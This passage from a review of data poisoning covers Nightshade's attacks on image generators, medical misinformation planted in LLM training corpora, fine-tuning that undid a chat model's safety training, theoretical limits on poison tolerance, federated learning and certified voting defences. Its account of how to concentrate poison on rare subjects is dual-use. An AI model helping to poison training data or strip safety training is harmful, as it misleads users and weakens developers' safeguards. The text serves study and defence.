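Real models, however, use the same parameters for many subjects, so text about similar medicines also affects the answer and may weaken the attack. The relevant quantity is therefore all the clean data that affect the model's response to the attacked input, which is harder to count than mentions of one name.

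### Rare subjects in image generators

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on models that generate pictures from a written prompt. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images used to train such models, 92% of the nouns in the captions each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Even "dog" appears with only about 0.1%. Many people had thought these models practically immune to poisoning because they learn from hundreds of millions of images in total.

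Their attack aims to make a model draw the wrong thing whenever a prompt mentions a certain subject, for instance a cat instead of a dog. The ordinary word for the subject is enough to trigger it. To test a basic version, they trained a model from scratch on one million captioned images, plus mismatched pairs of captions and pictures. They attacked 121 subjects, which had on average 2,260 clean images related to them. Human raters judged the attack successful 82% of the time with 500 poisoned images and 98% of the time with 1,000. Five hundred images are 0.05% of that dataset but 18% of the images related to the subject.

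The optimised attack, which gave the paper its name, needed far fewer poisoned images, reaching a success rate of between 70% and 80% with about 50. Shan and colleagues explain that clean images of dogs differ greatly in breed, background and caption, so they push the parameters in different directions and their effects partly cancel out. Shan and colleagues designed the poisoned images to all push in the same direction. Hoang's proof about models with many parameters relies on the same kind of cancellation.

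Shan and colleagues then added more clean images related to the attacked subject and measured how many poisoned images the attack needed to succeed more than 90% of the time. The number rose in proportion to the related clean images, at about 2% of them. Dilution therefore works against this attack if the added images are related to the attacked subject. They also found that rarer subjects were easier to attack, and that the number of images on related subjects predicted the difficulty better than the number of captions containing the subject's name.

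The paper's best-known result, that fewer than 100 images can take over a prompt in the much larger Stable Diffusion XL, needs more caution. Shan and colleagues updated the finished model on 100,000 new images plus the poison, rather than training it from scratch. The original training data of such models contained on average 986,000 images related to each attacked subject, roughly 0.16% of 600 million. An update set with the same proportions would have only about 160 related images. The poisoned images therefore competed with a few hundred clean ones at most during the update, although they also had to override what the model had already learned.

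Nobody has tested the 2% figure for training from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic. If it held, the number of poisoned images an attacker needed would vary enormously by subject. "Alien" and its related terms account for 0.012% of the images, or 72,000, so an attacker would need about 1,400 poisoned ones. "Night" and its related terms account for 1.69%, or 10 million, which would require about 200,000.

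### Medical misinformation

Medical text has the same imbalance between common and rare subjects. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) counted how often medical concepts occur in The Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. There is therefore much more clean text to contradict a false claim about a common condition than one about a particular drug.

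*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the risks of using language models in medicine, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation and tested the resulting models. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the data, a hundred times as much. Still, 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus is a million tokens, which is more than a handful of documents.

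The increase is modest, but scores on standard language benchmarks, which ask few questions about any one subject, did not change at all.

### Groups of inputs

Rarity alone does not determine how vulnerable a subject is to poisoning. In experiments on subpopulation attacks, which aim to spoil a model's output for one group of people or inputs, the smallest groups in a dataset were often not the easiest to attack.

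Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, start from a theoretical model similar to the calculation above. In this model, a learner treats each group entirely separately and chooses its most common label, so an attacker who flips more than half of a group's labels controls the result. They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on real data to see how far this holds. In one dataset, language models of four sizes had to classify internet comments as toxic or not, and the attacker flipped two thirds of the labels in one group.

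| Size of the attacked group | Average loss of accuracy on the group, by model |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 comments | 1 to 13 percentage points |
| 200 to 5,000 comments | 27 to 61 percentage points |
| More than 5,000 comments | 82 to 84 percentage points |

The pattern was similar for photographs of celebrities. The smallest groups lost about 6 to 12 points of accuracy, and the largest lost about 62 or 63.

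The fixed-share problem also arises within a single dataset. Flipping the labels on two thirds of a group of 30 comments gives the attacker 20 poisoned examples, while flipping the same share of the largest group, which has 31,282 comments, gives more than 20,000. Twenty examples were too few for the models to learn to distinguish the group, so they still treated its comments like any others. The experiments don't show that small groups are safe from an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples, because an attacker who adds new examples instead of relabelling existing ones could add many times more than the group contains.

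The size of the model mattered most for groups in the middle. For one group, 314 non-toxic comments mentioning Buddhists, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points in the smallest model and by 82 points in one of the larger ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute such differences to the greater capacity of large models to memorise unusual examples. A small model has to treat the group much like its neighbours, so clean data about the neighbours protect it. A larger model can learn a separate rule for the group, which removes that protection.

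*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* examines the effect of neighbouring data in the simpler setting of linear classifiers. The attack adds poisoned points one at a time until the model misclassifies at least half of the target group. In artificial two-dimensional data, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack. A group in the middle of a cluster took more than 800 poisoned points, because a straight boundary could not misclassify it without also misclassifying many of the points around it.

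The same attack targeted 2,736 groups in US census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The clean model had mostly classified these groups correctly. The difficulty of attacking a group had no clear relation to its size, and it varied widely among groups of similar size. The attack needed 1,490 poisoned examples for people who had never married and 281 for divorced people in craft and repair jobs, though the clean model had made no errors on either group. The best predictor of difficulty was how much the loss on all the clean data would rise if the model misclassified the group. An attack was also often easier when many people with the same characteristics did earn more than $50,000, since their records already moved the model toward the prediction the attacker wanted.

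### Individual targets

The success of attacks on a single input varies just as much. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, targeted 100 photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training images in ten classes. In each attack, they poisoned 1% of the training images to try to make the model assign one photograph to one of the nine wrong classes. They tried every combination of photograph and wrong class eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded all eight times for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

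To predict which photographs would resist poisoning, Xu and colleagues trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often each photograph was labelled correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded on average 47% of the time against aeroplanes that the models nearly always got right, and 94% of the time against those they most often got wrong. The finished model's confidence could not replace this measure. In one comparison, two sets of aeroplane photographs both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one and 91% of the other.

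The measure predicts attack success better at the extremes than in between. Across 200 randomly chosen photographs, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for a different attack.

These differences matter most when the attacker has few poisoned examples. For photographs of dogs, an attack with 500 poisoned images (1%) succeeded at least 96% of the time on both the hardest and the easiest targets. With 50 poisoned images (0.1%), it succeeded 66% of the time on the easiest targets but only 26% on the hardest. An estimate of how many poisoned examples an attack needs therefore depends heavily on which targets the researchers chose.

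The prediction failed on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, twice as many as CIFAR-10, but only 500 in each of its 200 classes, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10 has per class. In one test, an attack with 50 poisoned images succeeded 66% of the time on the photographs predicted to be hardest to attack and 25% of the time on those predicted to be easiest, though results varied widely in both groups. Xu and colleagues think that 500 images per class were too few for the models to learn well, which made the models' outputs erratic during training.

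## Attackers who control a large share of the data

A larger dataset does not weaken an attacker who controls a fixed share of it. Above a certain share, no amount of data is enough to recover the truth.

### Half the data

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 heights, half clustered around 170 cm and half around 180 cm, with the same spread, and an attacker invented one of the halves. The true mean is 170 cm if the taller half is fake and 180 cm if the shorter half is. The data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can show which mean is correct. With 10 million heights, an analyst could estimate the two centres more precisely but still couldn't tell which was the true mean.

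*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes this argument for false data that differ from the true data only in location. The argument also applies to labels. If half the labels on a certain kind of email are false, "spam" and "not spam" appear equally often, so the labels carry no information about whether such email is spam.

### A lower limit for accurate models

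An attacker who only wants to keep a model from being accurate needs much less than half. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that no learning method can guarantee an error below e once the attacker's share of the data reaches

$$\varepsilon=\frac{e}{1+e}$$

For an error of 5%, that is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The limit is the same for a thousand examples and for a billion.

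A simplified version of their proof needs only one common input. Suppose a newsletter makes up 5% of all honest mail, and two possible spam rules disagree only on whether the newsletter is spam. A dataset of a million messages has 952,381 clean ones, including 47,619 copies of the newsletter with the correct label. The attacker adds 47,619 more copies with the opposite label. Both labels now appear equally often whichever rule is true, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 5%. In general, if the newsletter's share of honest mail is e, the labels balance when the poisoned share of the dataset, ε, equals (1−ε)e. Solving for ε gives the formula, ε = e/(1+e). An attacker with more than this share can make the surplus examples honest.

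Below the limit, more data does help, but the amount needed rises steeply near it. If the attacker's share falls short of the limit by Δ, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{e}{\Delta^2}+\frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, where d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. With e at 5% and d at 10, ignoring constants, this comes to 1,500 examples when the attacker is one percentage point below the limit and 60,000 when the attacker is a tenth of a point below it.

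The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that labels the newsletter by tossing a coin would be wrong about it only half the time. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) uses this kind of randomness to reach the best possible error, ½ · ε/(1−ε), for any set of rules that is learnable from clean data. This makes an error of 5% achievable with up to about 9.1% of the data poisoned. Blanc also shows that the randomness is unnecessary if no single input is very common, which is true of most photographs. The error still cannot fall below a minimum that depends only on the poisoned share.

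Learning theorists call noise "nasty" when the attacker can choose which clean examples to overwrite, and "malicious", following Kearns and Li, when chance decides which examples the attacker controls. In the newsletter case, a nasty attacker overwrites half of the correct copies with false ones, which takes only 2.5% of the data. Coin tosses raise this figure to about 3.3%, by Blanc's results. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a nasty attacker can also make learning much harder computationally. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they constructed problems in which a fast learning method copes with a given share of malicious noise but no fast method copes with even a small fraction of that share of nasty noise. This happens only when the method is designed for one known distribution of inputs, and the two kinds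 of noise are about equally hard to handle for methods that must work on any distribution.

All these limits describe the best possible learner on the least favourable data. Ordinary training can do far worse, as it did on the Enron emails.

### Why random errors are different

A dataset can have far more errors than this and still be useful if the errors are random. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, use the example of a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from past searches, some of which recorded the wrong result. Suppose each record is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A rule that misjudges a share e of travellers will then disagree with the records at a rate of

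$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+e(1-2\eta)$$

If a fraction η of the records are wrong, the perfect rule disagrees with that fraction of them. When η is 40%, a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 41% of the records. The noise shrinks the gap between the two rules from five percentage points to one, but the perfect rule still disagrees with fewer records. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) explains that choosing the best-fitting rule still works because the noise preserves this ranking.

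Because sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, a gap one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many examples to detect. The data needed therefore grows as 1/(1−2η)²:

| Labels flipped at random | Data needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times |

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, so no learning method can avoid needing this extra data, even one that receives its examples in quantum form. When each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the labels are random and no amount of data is enough.

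The method must also rely on frequencies instead of single examples. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes a simple algorithm that permanently drops a condition from its rule as soon as one example contradicts it. The algorithm works well on clean data, but one wrong label can ruin the rule. A version that counts how often each condition fails can learn at any noise rate below one half.

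Random errors stop being harmless if they are concentrated on one kind of input. In a small example from Angluin and Laird, a tenth of the inputs have the wrong label 60% of the time, and the rest have it 48% of the time. Fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall (49.2%), but the rule that fits the data best is wrong about every input in the first group, and more data only makes that rule more certain to fit best. An attacker can concentrate errors this way deliberately, with a much smaller total share of wrong labels.

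### Neural networks with mostly random labels

Neural networks tolerated large amounts of random label noise even in 2017, when they were much smaller than today's. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added others with random labels. With 100 randomly labelled images for each clean one, a network still classified 91% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. Counting the random labels that happened to be right, only about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, with ten randomly labelled images for each clean one, accuracy was 85%.

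These networks still needed enough clean data. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000, about 23-fold. The 1/(1−2η)² rule, though derived for two classes, predicts about 21-fold.

Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the parameter changes from random labels roughly cancel within each batch of training examples, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make training more robust. In another test, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they increasingly skewed the errors towards one wrong answer. The network stayed accurate until that answer was almost as common as the correct one, the same tie as in the two clusters of heights. They deliberately used noise that was not adversarial, whereas an attacker would avoid the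 cancellation, as Shan and colleagues did with Nightshade.

### Learning when most of the data is false

Even when an attacker controls more than half of the data, a learner can still narrow down the possible answers. If only a fifth of a set of heights is honest, the attacker can invent at most four other clusters of the same size, so an analyst who reports the centres of all five will include the true one. This is list-decodable learning, in which the method returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate.

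Charikar and colleagues proved that, for many problems in high dimensions, including estimating a mean, an algorithm can efficiently produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct. False data can't shift an answer very far if they resemble the honest data, and they form separate clusters if they differ strongly. If a share α of the data is honest, the length of the list depends on 1/α and not on the size of the dataset. The best estimate of the mean on the list has an error of roughly σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ is an upper limit on the spread of the honest data in any direction. That is about 2.2σ when a fifth of the data is honest and 4.5σ when a twentieth is.

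A small set of trusted examples can then pick out the right answer. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m trusted examples, so a list of 1,000 candidates needs only about twice as many as a list of 32. A developer with a huge crowdsourced dataset might gain more from carefully checking a few dozen examples than from collecting another million unchecked ones. The proofs require the honest data to have limited spread and the loss function to have a single valley, and neural networks don't meet the second condition.

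### Attacks that need a large share

Some attacks are useful only if the attacker can alter nearly all of the training data. "Unlearnable examples" are images that their owners have altered slightly so that a model trained on them learns little of use. Owners usually do this to protect their images, for instance to stop a company from training on photographs it has scraped without permission. Researchers commonly assume that every training image has been altered.

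The effect is much weaker if some clean images remain. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) note that earlier attacks on neural networks, including unlearnable examples, lowered accuracy noticeably only when a large share of the training data was poisoned, sometimes more than half. They also tested gradient matching, which others had used to make unlearnable examples, by adding the poisoned images to a clean training set. On CIFAR-10, with as many poisoned images as clean ones, accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points from 95%.

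Altering one person's holiday photographs will not stop a model from learning what a beach looks like, because millions of unaltered beach photographs dilute the effect. It has a better chance of hiding that person's face, provided that friends don't post unaltered photographs of it.

Lu and colleagues' main question was how much poison an attacker needs to produce one particular set of parameters chosen in advance. Training stops at the chosen parameters w only if the pull of the poisoned examples there cancels that of the clean ones. Let g be the strength with which the average clean example pulls w back towards zero. In logistic regression, a poisoned example that w fits badly pulls in the same direction as the clean data, and one that w fits very confidently hardly pulls at all. The most useful examples lie in between, and their pull never exceeds about 0.28, however extreme their features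 are. The attacker therefore needs

$$\frac{\text{poisoned examples}}{\text{clean examples}}\ \ge\ \frac{g}{0.28}$$

The threshold is a ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so doubling the clean data doubles the number of poisoned examples required. Least-squares regression doesn't limit how strongly an example can pull on the parameters, so any share of poisoned data can be enough if its values are extreme. In logistic regression with two fixed labels, the same is true only for target parameters that the clean data do not pull towards zero, so Hoang's argument about a single extreme example doesn't apply to every target.

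To test the threshold on larger models, Lu and colleagues directly changed the parameters of trained models to make them inaccurate, then searched for poisoned images that would lead ordinary training to the same parameters. The table shows the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Poison equal to 3% of clean data | Poison equal to clean data | Poison at the threshold | Threshold as a share of all data |
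|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 23.0 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 53% |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 6.1 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 71% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 9.6 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 56% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 52% |

To force training to produce a model of their choice, attackers had to control about half the data or more. An attacker who only wants to do damage can succeed with less. On CIFAR-10, poison equal to 3% of the clean data caused about two thirds of the loss seen at the threshold for forcing a chosen model.

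The thresholds in the table are also less firm than the one for two-class logistic regression. For problems with more classes, Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. The limit they can prove is about four times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eleven times lower for TinyImageNet. On MNIST, some of the damage came from pixel values that no real image could have. When they restricted the poisoned images to the normal range, the convolutional network's loss at 3% fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points.

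### Who can control a large share

When a service fine-tunes a language model on a customer's own data, a malicious customer controls 100% of the fine-tuning set, as in the experiment where 100 harmful examples undid a chat model's safety training. A larger upload offers no protection because the same customer supplies all of it. The service could lower the customer's share by mixing in its own examples, or it could screen the upload and test the finished model.

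A developer who builds a training set from five published collections of equal size gives each publisher control of a fifth of it, far above the Kearns and Li limit for a model with 5% error. An attacker can also control most of the data on one rare subject, such as the medicine in the earlier example, while controlling almost none of the data overall.

The assumption that an attacker controls a large share of the data is hardest to justify in federated learning, where many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains on its own data and sends the resulting change in parameters to a server, which averages the changes. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) criticises leading work on attacks for assuming that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, and work on defences for assuming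 up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling about 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, consider much smaller shares realistic. They assume that an attacker who poisons the data on devices controls at most 0.1% of clients, and that one who takes over the training software and sends altered parameter changes directly controls at most 0.01%. They tested attacks that lower overall accuracy, including stronger ones they designed, against plain averaging with no defence.

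| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Altered parameter changes from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With existing defences in place, even data poisoning attackers who controlled 1% of the clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against poisoned data. Data poisoning had no effect in collaborations of up to a hundred banks or hospitals, even with plain averaging.

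Defending against an unrealistically strong attacker can also reduce accuracy. In a comparison with 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum, a defence that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%. A trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter, matched plain averaging, so preparing for an attacker who controls a large share of the data need not reduce accuracy.

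The case is strong for poisoned data but weaker for altered parameter changes, which lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 points on two of the three datasets when just one client in ten thousand sent them. On Gboard that would be 100,000 phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attainable. Their estimates also depend on how hard it is to compromise real devices. A service that lets anyone register new clients cheaply could face a much larger share of malicious clients, particularly while it has few honest users. Because they studied only general losses of accuracy, their results don't show how many clients an attacker would need to plant a backdoor.

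## How the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset

An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one chosen input can use every poisoned example to target that input. Learning theorists model this as a game in which the learner draws N examples at random and the attacker, who knows both the examples and the target input, replaces up to k of them. The learner then trains on the result without knowing which input is the target. A robust learner still gets most inputs right, even though the attacker may prepare different poisoned examples for each one.

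### Budgets that grow more slowly than the dataset

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) prove in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that if the number of poisoned examples, k, grows more slowly than the dataset size, N, a learner can still learn any kind of rule that it could learn from clean data. Their simplest method trains only on a random sample of √(N/k) examples, which has at most a √(k/N) chance of containing a poisoned one. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned, the sample has 100 examples and the chance is at most 1%. If 100 of 100 million are poisoned, the sample has 1,000 examples and the chance is at most 0.1%.

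This works only if the attacker can't predict which examples the learner will pick. Gao and colleagues defend against an attacker who can by splitting the dataset into about √(kN) parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. With a million examples (N) and 100 poisoned ones (k), there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the poison can reach at most 1% of the parts. The vote also provides a certificate for each answer, stating how many changes to the data provably cannot alter it. The proofs assume that the clean examples are independent draws from one source and that some rule available to the learner is perfectly accurate.

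If k grows in proportion to N, the attacker may be able to force a failure on almost any input. Gao and colleagues prove this with points on two circles, one above the other, where the upper points have one label and the lower points the other. The learner has to find the plane that separates them. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the diagonally opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits all the data but misclassifies the target. The altered dataset looks just like clean data for which the tilted plane is correct, so a learner that would classify the target correctly given that clean data must misclassify it here. Any fixed share of poisoned examples, however small, is enough once the dataset is large.

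Gao and colleagues also attacked several kinds of model trained on real data. The more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely, which makes it easier to change a model's prediction at a single point.

### The error an attacker can force

The attack on the two circles works against learners whose error on clean data would shrink to zero. A learner that accepts a small permanent error can do much better. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that the lowest error anyone can guarantee is of the order of

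$$d\,\varepsilon=\frac{d\,k}{N}$$

where d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, this error shrinks as the dataset grows. With a fixed share, it stays the same.

Their method also splits the data and takes a vote, but each part has only about 1/(7ε) examples. At 1% poison that is 14 examples, regardless of the size of the dataset. An attacker with this budget can flip only about 1% of the points on the two circles, so most parts contain no flipped points. However, a model trained on 14 examples is crude, and a larger dataset adds more such models without improving them.

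The factor d reflects the attacker's ability to concentrate the poison. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, illustrate this with d coins, each with its own bias and an equal share of the data. With ten coins, an attacker who controls 0.1% of all the tosses can control 1% of one coin's tosses. For the same reason, the rare medicine was an easier target than the size of the whole dataset suggested. The Kearns and Li limit, which concerns overall accuracy, has no such factor.

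These results assume that some available rule is perfect. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that when no rule is perfect, for instance because similar inputs have different labels, the attacker can add about √(dε) to the error, up to logarithmic factors, even against the best learner. If d is 10 and 0.1% of the data is poisoned, that is about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point when a perfect rule exists, ignoring constants. The learner must make some of its choices at random to keep the added error this low.

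### Attacks that change about √N examples

Randomness in a learner's predictions helps it resist poisoning. Suppose a learner predicts the next toss of a fair coin by choosing whichever side came up more often in N earlier tosses. The number of heads typically differs from N/2 by about √N/2. An attacker who knows the next toss can therefore nearly always tip the majority to the wrong side by changing √N earlier tosses, which is 1% of 10,000 tosses or 0.1% of a million. This raises the learner's error from 50% to nearly 100%. A learner that instead predicts heads with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads is much harder to manipulate, because a few changed tosses barely affect that probability.

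Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that a similar attack exists against every deterministic learner, meaning one that always produces the same model from the same data. Let p be the probability, over the random draw of the clean training set, that the model gets the chosen input wrong anyway. An attacker can raise this to at least 1 − q by changing no more than

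$$k=\sqrt{N\,\ln\frac{1}{p\,q}}$$

examples. Raising the probability of failure from 1% to 99% takes at most 679 changes in a dataset of 50,000 and 6,786 in one of 5 million. The attack works because almost every possible training set differs in only about √N places from one that would produce the mistake. The replacement examples even have correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose them.

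However, the attacker must know the entire training set and the exact training procedure. The theorem also proves only that suitable replacements exist, and finding them could take an impractical amount of computation. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives efficient algorithms for a related attack, which alters the input to a trained model instead of its training data.

Gao and colleagues proved that learning remains possible when the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than N, as the square root of N does. This attack is compatible with their proof because p need not stay at 1%. When many models vote, an accidental failure requires at least half of them to be wrong at once. If each of 100 independently trained models is wrong 20% of the time, this happens less than once in ten million cases, and the probability keeps falling exponentially as the number of models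 grows. When p is exponentially small, ln(1/p) is large, and the formula no longer guarantees that a small number of poisoned examples is enough for the attack.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The VC dimension of a neural network is usually too large to give a useful estimate of how many poisoned examples a developer can tolerate on a particular task. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, where n, the sample complexity, is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to get an input right with some fixed probability. If the conjecture holds, an attacker who exceeds this limit, knows the distribution of the clean data, and can both add and remove examples could reduce any learner to guessing.

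If one example in n is poisoned, a random batch of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't count on getting a clean batch large enough to learn from. The table compares this one-in-n limit, for a task with n = 1,000, with the number of changes that are enough for Mahloujifar and colleagues' attack to raise the probability of failure from 1% to 99%.

| Dataset size N | Tolerable count, about N/n | Changes sufficient for the √N attack |
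|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 (0.1%) | 679 (1.4%) |
| 5 million | 5,000 (0.1%) | 6,786 (0.14%) |
| 500 million | 500,000 (0.1%) | 67,861 (0.014%) |

A dataset a hundred times larger tolerates a hundred times as many poisoned examples, but their share stays at 0.1%. The difficulty of the task determines that share. A task that needs 10,000 clean examples would tolerate only 0.01%, or 5 poisoned examples in 50,000 and 500 in 5 million. In the last row, the √N attack needs far fewer changes than the conjecture's limit, but that few are enough only against a learner that still fails 1% of the time by accident. A well-designed vote over 500 million examples would fail far less often.

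The number n depends on the input as well as the task. Wang and colleagues note that handwritten 1s are easier to recognise than 8s, so they expect 1s to be harder to attack. For a rare subject, n is large because most examples are about something else. In the earlier dataset of 100 million examples, 500 are about a rare medicine. If a model needs five of those to answer correctly, n is about 1 million and N/n is 100. Adding 900 million examples on other subjects raises n to 10 million and leaves N/n at 100.

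Wang and colleagues prove the rule in simplified settings. In one, the examples already form a separate cluster for each of c classes, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes about c clean examples, and poisoning about 1/c of the data defeats any defence. In another, the learner must memorise m unrelated inputs one by one, and the corresponding figures are m and 1/m. For classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points, they prove that the learner needs at least about c/Δ clean examples and that poisoning about Δ/c of the data is enough to defeat it, where Δ is between 0 and 1 and is small when the input is almost equally close to two classes. All three proofs exclude learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers "cat".

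When the data are noisy, N/n (the dataset size divided by the number of examples the learner needs) can be much too low as an upper limit on the tolerable number of poisoned examples, though it may still be useful as a cautious estimate. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 tosses to identify the more common side with 90% confidence, so N/n for a million tosses is about 240. But about 510,000 of those tosses would be heads, so an attacker would have to change about 10,000 of them to produce a tie and defeat a learner that goes with the majority.

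The rule also doesn't carry over easily to indiscriminate attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the tolerable number of poisoned examples over all inputs. Suya and colleagues object that this treats each input as if it had its own set, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to damage the whole range of inputs with a single set.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Whether or not the conjecture holds in general, a defender can reach a tolerance proportional to N/n with Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It is a certified defence, meaning a training method with a proof that a prediction cannot change unless more than a stated number of examples are poisoned. It has three steps:

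1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to one part of the dataset. The formula uses only the example's own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part. The random seed and the order of the examples are fixed, so the same part always produces the same model.
3. All the models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

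Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it changes only one model and at most one vote. A poisoned example cannot move other examples into different parts, because each example's content alone determines its part. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the affected model's vote.

Suppose 240 models vote on a photograph, with 150 for "stop sign" and 90 for "speed limit". Each vote that the attacker switches narrows the gap of 60 by two. After 29 switches, "stop sign" still leads by 121 to 119. After 30, the vote is tied at 120 each, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. The prediction is therefore certified against 30 added or removed examples if that rule favours "stop sign", and 29 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in different parts of the dataset,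 so the prediction is certified against only 15 or 14 alterations.

If each part has 1,000 examples, this vote requires a dataset of 240,000. With a hundred times as much data and parts of the same size, 24,000 models would vote. If the votes split in the same proportions, the certificate would cover 3,000 changes instead of 30, which is 0.0125% of the data in both cases.

A certificate guarantees that the poison did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

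### Certified numbers and their cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table shows how many training images could be added or removed with half of the test images still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset and size | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
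| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are almost the same size, but the best certificate for MNIST covers more than 50 times as many changes to the training set. Digits are easy to classify, so each model needs only 20 to 50 images, and the dataset can train enough models to outvote a large number of poisoned ones. Photographs need far more images per model, which leaves fewer models to vote. Splitting CIFAR-10 into more parts made the certificates worse because the models became too inaccurate to agree.

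Voting also reduces accuracy much more for photographs. The vote classified 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for the ordinary network in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

The developer can get better results if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then learn general visual features from all the images, without their labels, and split up only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version was still 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels.

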